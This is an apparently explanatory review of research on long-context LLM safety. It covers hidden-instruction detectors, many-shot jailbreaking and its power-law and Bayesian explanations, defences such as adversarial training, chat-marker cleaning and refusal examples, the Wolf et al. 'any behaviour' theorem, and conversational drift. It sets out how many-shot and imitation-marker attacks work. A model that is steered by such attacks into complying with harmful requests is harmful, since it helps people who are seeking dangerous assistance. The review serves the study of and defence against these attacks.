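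Another approach is to scan documents for hidden instructions before the model reads them. Most of the nine detectors in LongPIBench either flagged nearly every clean document or missed a large share of the attacks. Splitting each document into short segments and checking them separately caught more attacks but raised more false alarms, partly because each segment is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean segments, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 100 clean segments is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, it could wrongly flag only about one segment in 10,000, and a longer document would require an even lower error rate.

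### Is length itself the cause?

A long input usually differs from a short one in other ways too. The request may be further from the end, for example. Older models tended to overlook material in the middle of a long text, which researchers call the "lost in the middle" effect. Chroma tried 11 positions for its hidden sentence and found no notable difference, and Fu and colleagues also found little sign of the effect. But position matters for other tasks. In Chroma's copying test, models were more likely to place the odd word correctly if it came near the beginning. In the AgentHarm experiment, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast got worse more slowly when the padding came before the task, which left the instructions close to where the agent started work. Hidden instructions to approve a piece of code succeeded 53 per cent of the time at the front of the file and 87 per cent at the end.

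Results at a given length, such as 100,000 tokens, also depend on the kind of text added. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on AgentHarm's harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction and lowest when it was a list of other tasks. Random tokens did more damage than coherent text, but Chroma found that models did better when it shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays than when it left them in order. The two results may be compatible, since shuffled essays, unlike random tokens, still consist of ordinary sentences.

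Researchers disagree about how much of the effect remains after controlling for these other factors. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, studied many-shot jailbreaking, which uses many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with either many short examples or fewer long ones, and found that success depended mainly on context length rather than the number of examples. When they replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, ordinary prose or meaningless filler, the attacks worked about as well or better in several models. The success rate rose sharply near 128,000 tokens.

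Below that point, however, attack success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum. Most of the runs also included an instruction that pushed the model to comply, so length was not the only influence on the results. With a safe instruction instead, the models resisted much better and were vulnerable mainly near the maximum length. The main models were Llama and Qwen models from 2024, whose longest supported input was also 128,000 tokens. The experiment therefore can't show whether 128,000 tokens is itself risky or whether models become unreliable near the limit of their own window. Nearness to the limit can't fully explain the changes with length, since Grok 4 Fast deteriorated between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens despite a window of two million.

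In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They started with inputs whose arrangement already made Qwen-3-8B answer most harmful questions, then added irrelevant text without changing that arrangement. The attack success rate was 82 per cent at 936 tokens and 79 per cent at 4,000 tokens. With 100 harmful questions, a three-point difference is well within chance, so the extra text had no measurable effect.

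Both findings can be true. Four thousand tokens is about 3 per cent of the length at which the first group saw the sharp rise, and in that group's results success generally fell just after 1,000 tokens. An attack that already works 82 per cent of the time also has little room to improve. LongPIBench shows a similar pattern. Models with no defence were vulnerable at every length, and extra text made a large difference only to the defences that had worked on short inputs.

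A better test would start with an attack that rarely works on short inputs, keep its arrangement fixed, and lengthen the input to several hundred thousand tokens on a model whose context window is much larger than that. Neither group did this. A developer choosing a limit can't assume that the flat result up to 4,000 tokens would hold at 128,000. But a limit of 4,000 tokens would not have stopped either attack, because both already worked at around 1,000.

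## What is many-shot jailbreaking, and can it be prevented?

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack in which someone fills a model's context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then adds a harmful request. A model that would refuse that request on its own becomes more likely to comply as the number of examples grows. Several defences stop most of these attacks in experiments, but their inventors tested them on inputs much shorter than a million tokens, and mostly against attackers who did not know about the defences.

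### Anthropic's 2024 study

Researchers had already studied attacks with a handful of examples. Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic tried hundreds, which longer context windows had made possible. They ran most of their experiments on the company's Claude 2.0 model.

One set of questions consisted of requests that break AI companies' usage rules, for example on deception, discrimination or violence. Another consisted of yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. The questions in the last set were harmless, and the attack succeeded if the model replied with an insult. The attack didn't work at all with five examples but worked consistently with 256. For the rule-breaking requests, the share of harmful answers had still not levelled off when the input reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

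"Many-shot Jailbreaking" used the personality questions to compare models from different companies. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) give the harmful answers. Giving a psychopath's answers to a questionnaire doesn't help anyone commit a crime, so this result is better evidence of how easily examples change a model's answers than of how dangerous those changes are.

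The number of examples is only a rough guide to the length of the input. If the 70,000-token inputs were the ones with 256 examples, each example averaged about 270 tokens, and a 4,000-token window from early 2023 would have held only about 15. But Llama 2 accepted at most 4,096 tokens, so 128 personality examples could fit only if they averaged 32 tokens or fewer. The attack therefore needed a long window to get detailed harmful answers, but not to get a "yes" or "no".

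Another group within the team used its own code to repeat the experiment on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded more often than the other attacks in HarmBench, sometimes by a wide margin. The study also noted that the plain form of the attack required API access to the model, because chat products such as ChatGPT didn't let users insert an invented conversation.

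### The power law

Counting successful attacks reveals little when they are rare, because even a large sample may contain none. Anthropic's researchers therefore also measured the probability the model assigned to a particular harmful answer, which they could calculate without the model having to produce it.

They worked with the negative logarithm of this probability, −log P. It is 0 when the model is certain to give the answer, about 0.7 when the probability is 50 per cent, 4.6 at 1 per cent and 13.8 at one in a million. A lower number means a more successful attack. Averaged over many requests, it followed this formula:

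average of −log P = C n^(−a) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and K is the level the curve approaches as n grows. C is how far above K the curve starts, since with one example n^(−a) is 1 and the average is C + K. The exponent a determines how quickly extra examples lower the average. Each doubling of n multiplies the part above K by 2^(−a).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 8, a is 0.5 and K is 0. The attack then progresses like this:

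| Examples | −log P | Probability of the harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

This relationship is a power law. When K is 0, taking logarithms of both sides gives log(−log P) = log C − a log n, so plotting −log P against n with logarithmic scales on both axes gives a straight line with slope −a. If K is above 0, the line flattens out. With the straight line, a developer can measure a model's response to a few dozen examples and estimate its response to several hundred.

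The formula describes the probability of a particular text, not the probability that the model will comply in some form. The probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so even a fully compliant model is unlikely to produce any particular wording. In several of the study's experiments, −log P was above 100. A developer still has to generate and judge answers to learn what a given value means for the attack success rate.

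The same pattern appeared when the researchers gave models examples of harmless tasks, such as trivia, logic and common-sense questions. They also found that larger Claude 2.0 models had a higher value of *a* than smaller ones. The larger models therefore learned faster from the examples and needed fewer of them before the attack worked.

The law implies that adding examples never makes the attack weaker, but in Kim and colleagues' experiments it sometimes did. A curve fitted to attacks with a few hundred examples is also weak evidence about attacks with the several thousand that a million-token window could hold.

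### Why the examples work

Anthropic explains the attack as a special case of in-context learning. A model that sees many harmful questions followed by helpful answers will answer the next one too. This would explain why harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve, and why larger models, which tend to learn better from examples, are more vulnerable. It would also make the attack hard to prevent, because weakening the model's ability to learn from examples would take away something customers want.

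The similar curves don't prove a shared cause, since power laws describe many aspects of language models. Anthropic's researchers analysed two simplified mechanisms by which attention could copy patterns from earlier text, and both produced power laws. They left it to future work to test whether real models use either one.

#### Updating a guess about the assistant

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) proposed a more precise account. They treated the model as if it had several hypotheses about what kind of text it is reading and updated their probabilities by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence. In a simple version, one hypothesis is that the assistant in the text refuses harmful requests, and the other is that it complies. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the model has read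 any examples.

Suppose safety training has made the odds of a compliant assistant one to a million, and each example is twice as likely to appear if the assistant is compliant than if it is not. After n examples, the odds are 2^n to a million, which is about even after 20 examples and about a thousand to one in favour of compliance after 30. If further training lowers the starting odds to one to a billion, the attacker needs only ten more examples. To stop the attack, training would have to make each example weaker evidence that the assistant is compliant.

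Arora and colleagues found signs of this in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, by comparing versions before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. The training had lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but the model could still learn that behaviour from examples in the prompt, so many-shot jailbreaking still worked. They also trained small models from scratch on artificial data and found that a little extra training changed the prior but not the model's knowledge of the unwanted task. More training could suppress the task itself, though larger models needed more training to do so. Real safety training may be too small, compared with the training before it, to suppress harmful behaviour in this way.

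The Bayesian formula also predicted the results of the artificial experiments well. When the researchers fitted it to the first 5 per cent of each curve and used it to predict the rest, its average error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law. But on seven real models, the two formulas fitted about equally well. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models reason in a Bayesian way. The same assumption underlies a theorem that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour a model is capable of.

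#### Temporary fine-tuning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, studied the activations of two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes to represent text as it reads. They put different numbers of examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activations at the request's final token. They then plotted these activations on a two-dimensional map made from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts.

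With one example, the model's internal representation of the request fell among those of harmful prompts, and the model refused the request. With two, four and eight examples, the representation moved steadily towards those of harmless prompts, and with 16 it was fully among them, even though the wording of the request had not changed.

Chen and colleagues compare many-shot jailbreaking with fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an existing model's weights in small steps that each make the desired answers slightly more likely. They argue that reading a harmful example has much the same effect as one of these steps, except that the effect disappears when the call ends. On this view, an attacker who can only send text can temporarily change the model's behavior in ways that someone with access to the weights could make permanent.

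The measurements support a gradual shift, but the mathematical argument is weaker than the paper suggests. It assumes that the examples act like a fine-tuning step and then calculates the direction in which that step would move the activations. The formula also divides the combined effect of the examples by their number, so without a further assumption it doesn't explain why 16 examples should move the request further than two. Chen and colleagues describe the theory as an approximation that doesn't capture every detail of a model.

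Kim and colleagues found that harmless text or filler can work about as well as harmful examples. None of the explanations above easily accounts for this, because filler contains no harmful behaviour to learn. Length may also weaken refusals in some other way.

### Training a model to resist

Developers already use two kinds of safety training. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Anthropic's researchers tracked the power law as Claude models went through each kind. Both kinds of training raised C, which made the attack less likely to work with few examples, but neither lowered a.

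In the invented example above, if C doubled from 8 to 16, the attacker would need 256 examples instead of 64 to reach a probability of 37 per cent. Halving a instead would raise the number to 4,096. If a were 0, extra examples would make no difference. Anthropic's researchers therefore wanted a defence that reduced a to nearly 0 or raised K, but ordinary safety training did neither.

The researchers next trained models specifically against the attack, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless reply, and tested them with up to 30 examples. C rose again and a stayed roughly the same. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts gave the same result. In Anthropic's words, this training "merely delayed the jailbreak". The tests did, in a sense, allow for an attacker who knows about the training, since the obvious response is to add more examples, and this worked. The researchers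 accepted that a higher C might be enough to protect a model with a limited window, but warned that attackers have other ways to lower C again.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a better result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. Panickssery had also worked on the Anthropic study. The two trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal or a polite answer, and the rest were ordinary chats and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

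Ackerman and Panickssery combined this with input cleaning. A chat service uses special markers to show the model who wrote each message. Cleaning removes these markers from anything the user submits, so an invented conversation looks less like a real one. They assumed that attackers would know about the cleaning and use imitation markers instead.

The table shows the percentage of inappropriate replies to 100 attacks in each set, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each attack contained 48 examples, except in the third set of harmful requests, where each contained 28.

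| Type of attack | No defence | Cleaning only | Training only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Cleaning alone was enough for the harmful requests but not for the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because the model was too small to interpret the imitation markers. If so, cleaning might protect larger models less well.

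Unlike Anthropic's researchers, they found that training reduced the effect of additional examples. In three of the four sets, the trained model did not become more vulnerable as the number of examples grew. In the first set of harmful requests, it still became more vulnerable, though slowly, and they projected that jailbreaks would start to reappear at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens.

Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked better because it included attacks with imitation markers. Training on longer attacks may also have helped. Their training prompts contained up to 49 harmful requests or 65 insults, and they tested with no more than 48 examples. Anthropic trained with up to ten and tested with up to 30. The later study therefore shows that a model can learn to resist attacks of the lengths it has trained on, but doesn't test whether that resistance extends to longer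 ones. All its inputs fitted into 8,192 tokens, less than 1 per cent of a million-token window. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that developers could train on longer attacks if necessary.

The side effects were small. The trained model refused fewer harmless requests and learned new tasks from examples just as well. In ordinary long conversations, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's reply 53 per cent of the time and the trained model's 22 per cent, mainly, it seems, because of a change in style. Ackerman and Panickssery did not test attacks designed to get around the training. Anyone can also remove the protection from an open-weight model by training it again.

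### Adding text to the prompt

A service can also change the prompt before it reaches the model. Anthropic's researchers tried placing a warning about jailbreaks before and after the user's text. On requests involving deception, with 205 harmful examples in the prompt, this cut the attack success rate from 61 to 2 per cent. When they instead placed before the user's text examples of an assistant refusing harmful questions, the rate fell only to 54 per cent.

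The warning takes little compute and needs no training, but the 2 per cent figure comes from a standard attack, not one written to get past the warning. The researchers said more work was needed to learn whether the warning makes the model less useful. At the time, Anthropic said it was watching for variations that might evade its defences.

Chen and colleagues got much better results from refusal examples by placing them after the user's request. Their method adds a single example, which consists of a question about getting round a system's security checks and a short refusal. On HarmBench requests, it cut the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5 to 4.2 per cent. Ten refusal examples placed earlier, as in the method Anthropic had tried, reduced it only to 55 per cent.

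The paper is inconsistent about how many harmful examples produced the 63.5 per cent success rate on Llama. Its main table gives 32, but the text describes 63.5 per cent as Llama's highest rate, reached at 64. For Qwen2.5-7B, the table likewise gives 39.5 per cent at 32 examples, but the text describes a rise from 22 to 39.5 per cent between 32 and 256. The table may therefore contain each model's highest rate rather than its rate at 32 examples. The defence looks effective either way, because with it the success rate on Llama stayed at about 4 per cent or lower from 32 to 256 examples.

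Chen and colleagues tested the importance of position directly by moving the same refusal example around:

| Position of the refusal example | Attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- |
| No refusal example | 63.5% |
| Start of the context | 58.0% |
| Middle of the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the request | 4.2% |

The simplest versions of the theories don't easily explain this result. If the model only weighed evidence by Bayes' theorem, the order of the examples would not matter. If each example pushed the model's activations by a similar amount, one refusal could not outweigh dozens of harmful answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that a refusal has an unusually strong effect because safety training has taught the model to respond in much the same way to many different harmful requests. They also say the refusal example pulls the representation of the user's request back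 towards the harmful region. But in these models each token can affect only the tokens after it, so an example placed after the request must act on later tokens and can't change how the model has already represented the request.

The method added about 0.05 seconds to the response time and raised Llama's refusal rate for harmless but suspicious-looking questions only from 9.0 to 9.2 per cent. A rival method that trained the model on attacks raised that rate to 28 per cent, and 25 per cent of attacks still succeeded.

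Chen and colleagues tested their defence against four kinds of attack, none designed to get around it, and left more adaptive attackers to future work. This gap matters because the refusal example is fixed and appears in the published paper. An attacker could study the example and search for a prompt that still works when the service adds it.

Defences made of text may also weaken as the input gets longer. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that protective instructions in a system prompt worked well in short contexts but became less effective as padding grew, until the model did worse than with no instructions. Defences that altered the model's activations at every token remained effective. These experiments used other jailbreaks, so they don't show that Anthropic's warning or the refusal example would fail in the same way, particularly as both put text near the end of the input.

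Altering activations hasn't worked as well against many-shot jailbreaking itself. Ackerman and Panickssery tried many versions and found that the change was either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to disrupt the model's normal use of its context. This may be because their changes were designed to help the model distinguish its own words from the user's, while those in *Constitutional adapters* targeted refusal more directly.

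### How vulnerable are newer models?

The models in Anthropic's study date from 2023, and later models have been harder to attack this way. Chen and colleagues tested many-shot attacks using HarmBench requests and found that, with no added defence, they succeeded 10.2 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and 10.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding the single refusal example lowered these rates to 4.5 and 4.2 per cent. An automatic classifier judged the answers, so differences of a few points may partly be due to its mistakes.

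These inputs were short by current standards. Even with the refusal example included, the paper reports that they averaged 2,649 tokens for GPT-4o, about 2 per cent of its 128,000-token window. The 10 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an attacker filled the window. In a separate test of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, success rates still rose with the number of examples, reaching 10.7 and 12.1 per cent with 256 examples. The attack may be much less effective against newer models but still depend on length.

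A model that resists many-shot jailbreaking may still be vulnerable to other attacks. On one set of harmful requests, many-shot attacks succeeded against GPT-4o about 10 per cent of the time, but an attack that escalated gradually over several messages succeeded every time.

More recent evidence concerns jailbreaks in general. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. It did break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated cost differed more than a hundredfold between the most and least secure models.

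Classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs, can provide some of this protection. They can block a harmful answer even if the examples have changed the model's behaviour. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examined 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and reported that most of them do not defeat the classifiers now in use. But the strongest attackers can get past the classifiers, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, lost very little of its ability when jailbroken. A developer therefore can't assume that a successful attack will produce useless answers.

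A developer could measure fairly cheaply how its model responds to longer attacks. Because the power law uses probabilities rather than counts of successful attacks, even 100 prompts at each length could reveal a trend. Testing ten lengths, from 100,000 tokens to nearly a million, would take about 550 million tokens, or $4,400 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2. The developer would have to run the test with its defences on, using attacks written to defeat them. Outsiders can repeat the measurement only if the company lets them see the probabilities. Anthropic's researchers could not include Google DeepMind's models in their 2024 comparison because Google did not provide these probabilities.

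## Is there a proof that a long enough prompt can produce any behaviour?

One proof comes close. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) shows that if a model keeps even a slight tendency towards a bad behaviour, a long enough prompt can make that behaviour dominate. The proof relies on assumptions about how a model responds to its context, and real models may not meet them. Other researchers have proved a different claim, that a language model with unlimited memory can run any computer program.

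### The model as a mixture

A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text. Wolf and colleagues split these probabilities into two parts. The ill-behaved component, B, mostly produces text with some unwanted behaviour, such as insults. The well-behaved component, G, covers the rest. Before the model has read anything, B has a weight of w:

P(text) = w × B(text) + (1 − w) × G(text)

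The split is intuitive because some training data comes from rude sources and some from polite ones. Safety training makes w very small, but Wolf and colleagues assume that w stays above zero.

The proof assigns each sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's behaviour is the average score of the next sentence it would write. An attack succeeds if the prompt brings that average close to the ill-behaved component's average.

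A prompt does this by changing the weights of the two components. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of B after the model has read a prompt are:

w/(1 − w) × B(prompt)/G(prompt)

Suppose the prompt consists of sentences typical of B. Each is more probable under B than under G, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is the evidence it gives for B, measured in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. If each sentence gives d nats on average, n sentences give nd nats, so the odds grow to about w × e^(nd). To shrink the well-behaved component's weight to a small remainder, e0, the odds have to reach about 1/e0. Taking logarithms gives the length of the prompt in sentences:

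n ≈ (ln(1/w) + ln(1/e0)) / d

With invented values of one in a billion for w, 0.01 for e0 and 0.5 for d, the answer is (20.7 + 4.6)/0.5, or about 51 sentences. The theorem adds ln 4 to the numerator because it bounds the average score instead of the weight, which raises the answer to 54.

| Sentences read | Weight of the ill-behaved component |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0000001% |
| 20 | 0.002% |
| 30 | 0.3% |
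| 40 | 33% |
| 51 | 99% |

The model would behave badly almost every time at 51 sentences, but a tester who stopped at 30 would see bad behaviour only about once in 300 tries and might conclude that the model was nearly safe.

Making w ten times smaller adds only about 5 sentences to the required prompt, because the prompt's length depends on the logarithm of w, while halving d doubles the length. Weakening the evidence (lowering d) therefore protects a model far better than lowering the starting odds (w), as in Arora and colleagues' account of many-shot jailbreaking.

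### System prompts, conversations and picking the best reply

Wolf and colleagues extended the theorem to three common situations. In one, a protective system prompt gives evidence for the well-behaved component that the attacker must outweigh. The attack length needed therefore grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt, plus a smaller allowance for chance. If each protective sentence carried 1.5 times as much evidence as each of the attacker's, the attacker would need about 30 extra sentences to cancel 20 protective ones.

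In a conversation, the model's own replies have the same effect, because each refusal makes the next one more likely. An attacker who sends short messages therefore needs more text in total than one who sends a single long prompt, and the extra amount grows with the total length of the model's replies. But the attack can still succeed if each message is long enough to outweigh the reply before it. A limit on message length would take a model outside this theorem only if it kept messages too short to do that.

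A service can also generate several replies and show the user only the best-behaved one. Choosing among k replies adds ln(k)/d sentences to the attack. With d at 0.5, generating 100 replies to every message would force the attacker to write only about nine more sentences.

The theorems on system prompts and conversations need further assumptions. For example, the well-behaved component must always be less likely than the ill-behaved one to produce a bad sentence.

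### Experiments on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used two models as stand-ins. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model with safety training, on disagreeable statements. The copy represented the ill-behaved component and the original represented the well-behaved one. Each sentence the copy wrote gave about 20 nats of evidence, enough to multiply the odds by nearly 500 million.

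They then gave the chat model longer and longer texts written by a disagreeable copy of it, and classified its replies by hand. From the probabilities, they estimated that the replies would turn disagreeable after about three sentences, and the change came at roughly that length. A default protective prompt delayed it by about one sentence.

Across this behaviour and a second one, hostility to immigration, their estimates of ln(1/w) ranged from 18 to 30 and of d from 5 to 20. With these values and the same 1 per cent remainder, the theorem gives a prompt length of two to eight sentences. A context window from early 2023 could hold far more than that.

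These behaviours are mild compared with giving instructions for a weapon, and the researchers judged only the first sentence of each reply. A result in the paper's appendix is also a problem for the theory. Wolf and colleagues made two kinds of disagreeable copy. One wrote statements separated by line breaks, and the chat model kept behaving well when given them. The other included the markers that separate messages in a chat, and only its text changed the chat model's behaviour. But the estimate of 20 nats per sentence came from the first kind. If the chat model contained a component like that copy, even with a weight of one in ten trillion, a few of the copy's sentences should have brought it out. The format of the text seems to have mattered as much as the behaviour in it, which fits Ackerman and Panickssery's finding that removing chat markers stopped most many-shot attacks with harmful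 requests.

Wolf and colleagues also estimated d for the version of Llama 2 without safety training and found it about a fifth as large as for the chat model, though both estimates are rough. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so that each bad sentence is stronger evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training cut w from one in a thousand to one in a billion but raised d from 0.5 to 2.5. A successful attack would then need about 10 sentences instead of 23.

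### Where the argument can fail

Any set of probabilities can be split into two parts, so treating the model as a mixture assumes very little. The theorem's strength comes from two further conditions. The ill-behaved component must behave badly whatever text comes before, and each new sentence must keep adding evidence, however long the prompt already is.

Training could break the second condition. Suppose the well-behaved component, G, gives a high probability to conversations in which a user is abusive and the assistant stays polite. An abusive prompt would then be nearly as probable under G as under B, and would hardly shift the odds towards B.

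Wolf and colleagues show that the evidence per sentence may shrink as the prompt grows, provided that it doesn't shrink too fast. The required length is very sensitive to the rate. These are the lengths for the invented example above, with the first sentence always giving 0.5 nats:

| Evidence from the nth sentence, in nats | Sentences needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 51 |
| 0.5/√n | about 680 |
| 0.5/n | about 6 × 10^21 |
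| half as much as the sentence before | no length is enough |

In the third case, a successful prompt exists but is too long for any computer to store. In the last case, all the sentences together give at most one nat of evidence, so the odds less than triple. Anthropic's many-shot attacks follow a power law, in which each extra example helps less than the one before. This suggests that the evidence each sentence adds also shrinks in real models, but it doesn't show which row applies to them.

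#### Finding the prompt

The main theorem proves only that a suitable prompt exists. Texts from the ill-behaved component give at least nd nats of evidence on average, so at least one text must give that much. A further theorem shows that most sufficiently long texts from this component would work, if the evidence doesn't vary too much from text to text. But an attacker has no access to the component. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to stand in for it, which outsiders can do only if the model's weights are open. However, the main theorem gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest successful prompt, so an attacker may find one much shorter than that limit.

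#### Behaviours with no weight

If w is exactly zero, multiplying it by any amount of evidence still gives zero, and the theorem doesn't apply. A developer would find it hard to show that w is zero, because tests in which the behaviour never appears can only show that it is rare. Preventing the model from choosing improbable words doesn't make w zero, because words that are improbable after a short prompt can become probable after a long one.

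A model can also lack the knowledge that a behaviour requires. No prompt can extract the recipe for a secret compound from a model that has never learned it and cannot work it out. An attacker could put the recipe in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, but would gain nothing by doing so.

#### Finite windows

The proof allows prompts of any length. In a footnote, Wolf and colleagues say that the set of all texts can be replaced by the set of texts that fit the context window. With that change, the theorem no longer guarantees that a successful prompt exists if the required length is greater than the window. They acknowledge this in their conclusion, writing that limited prompt lengths "may serve as guardrails in theory". To work for the behaviours they measured on Llama 2, the limit would have to be a few sentences.

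#### Filters and later work

The theorem covers the model but not a separate filter that can block its answer. Picking the best of several replies doesn't count as such a filter, because the user always gets a reply. *Jailbreak Paradox* (Rao, Choudhury and Aditya, 2024), which is marked as work in progress, argues that no perfect jailbreak classifier can exist, but an imperfect one can still stop most attacks.

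*Mission Impossible* (2024) treats safety training statistically, as a process that could produce many different models, and derives a minimum probability that an attacker can jailbreak the resulting model on a given harmful topic. The result is narrower than Wolf and colleagues' theorem because the attacker can shift the model's answers only by a limited amount. Like that theorem, it holds only under its paper's assumptions.

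### Can a prompt make a model run any program?

Computer scientists have also asked what a model could compute with the right prompt. They compare it with a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols, one at a time, on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape.

A language model with a fixed context window can't produce every possible behaviour on its own. If it always picks the most probable token, its context determines what it does next. Each possible context is then one state of the model, and the number of states is finite, though it is about 10^5,000,000 for a million-token window. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that such a model is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and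 no other memory.

Schuurmans then gave a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, an external memory. A short program fetched a prompt from the memory, passed it to the model, saved the values from the model's answer and fetched the next prompt. He used this loop to imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Only 29 situations could arise, so he tested all of them, and the model answered correctly every time. With unlimited memory, the combination could therefore run any program. But Schuurmans called the model's behaviour brittle. Some other models failed, and he couldn't get this one to handle "if, then, else" instructions reliably.

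Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) used no separate memory in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. They wrote one system prompt that got Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply all 2,027 rules of another universal system correctly. But the model had to move along a text of unlimited length while adding its output to the end, and chat services don't run models this way.

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and proved that it can compute anything a computer can if the prompt contains the right program. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited room for reasoning. They set the transformer's weights by hand, so the result doesn't show that training produces a transformer with this property.

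#### The role of memory

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that many such proofs, including the one by Qiu and colleagues, let the context window and the numerical precision grow with the task. In their view, this describes a family of ever larger models and not the fixed one that a company deploys. For a fixed model, they found that computing power depends heavily on what the surrounding software does when the text outgrows the window:

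| Method | What the system can compute |
| --- | --- |
| Replace older text with a summary | at most what a finite automaton can |
| Slide the window along and add new tokens to the far end | anything that needs memory in proportion to the input |
| Read and write an unlimited external memory | anything a computer can |

So compaction lets a model work for longer but doesn't make it a universal computer. For example, a model that relies on summaries can't reliably check whether two arbitrarily long texts are identical, because once the texts are long enough, the summary has to leave something out.

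*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that a transformer of fixed size, with a context window of a given length, can solve the same problems as a Turing machine with memory proportional to that length. The window serves as working memory, so a longer one allows harder computations. These computations can be extremely slow. Earlier constructions needed a number of reasoning tokens proportional to the window length for each step of the simulated machine, or roughly a million tokens per step for a million-token window. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) shows that larger transformers can greatly reduce this number.

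#### What this means for safety

A model that can run any program may still refuse a request or stop partway through it. If someone writes a program that makes the model print dangerous instructions step by step, the information comes from the program, so its author must already have had it or known how to compute it. Jailbreaks are dangerous mainly because they release knowledge and skills that training has put into the weights, and proofs of universality don't address those.

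Universality limits what a developer can prove. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The same is true of a model with unlimited memory, so no test could predict everything such a system might do. For a model with a fixed window and no other memory, it is always possible in principle to determine whether it will stop, because it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier context and repeat itself. But this doesn't help in practice because there are far too many possible contexts to check, just as there are too many possible states of a laptop.

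Many agents can save notes to files and run code. Cui and colleagues point out that a system able to run ordinary computer programs is universal no matter which model it contains. Shortening such an agent's context window would therefore not by itself limit what it can compute.

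## How does a model's behaviour change over a long conversation?

Over a long conversation, a model may lose track of what the user wants, slip out of character, or grant requests that it refused at first. Researchers have measured all of these changes, and few of them grow steadily as the conversation gets longer. Some appear within a handful of messages and then level off, and the changes also depend heavily on what the user talks about.

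### Losing track of the task

People often begin with a vague request and fill in the details later. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects a model's answers. They took complete instructions from existing tests and split each into smaller pieces that together carried the same information. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn.

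All the models became very unreliable under these conditions, even those best at the tasks. When a model went wrong, it did not recover. Laban and colleagues call this getting "lost in conversation".

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a customer list, then mentions that the list is in a spreadsheet, and later that some customers appear twice. A model that wrote the whole program after the first message had to guess these details. Its guesses stay in the context for every later call, and the model may keep patching the old program when it should start again.

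Models handle a task better when all the details come in one message than when they are spread over several, and the number of tokens has little to do with this. An instruction delivered in five pieces may take up only a few hundred tokens, so a length cap would prevent the problem only if it ruled out conversation. A user who notices that a chat has gone wrong can start a new one and put all the details into one message.

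### Slipping out of an assigned character

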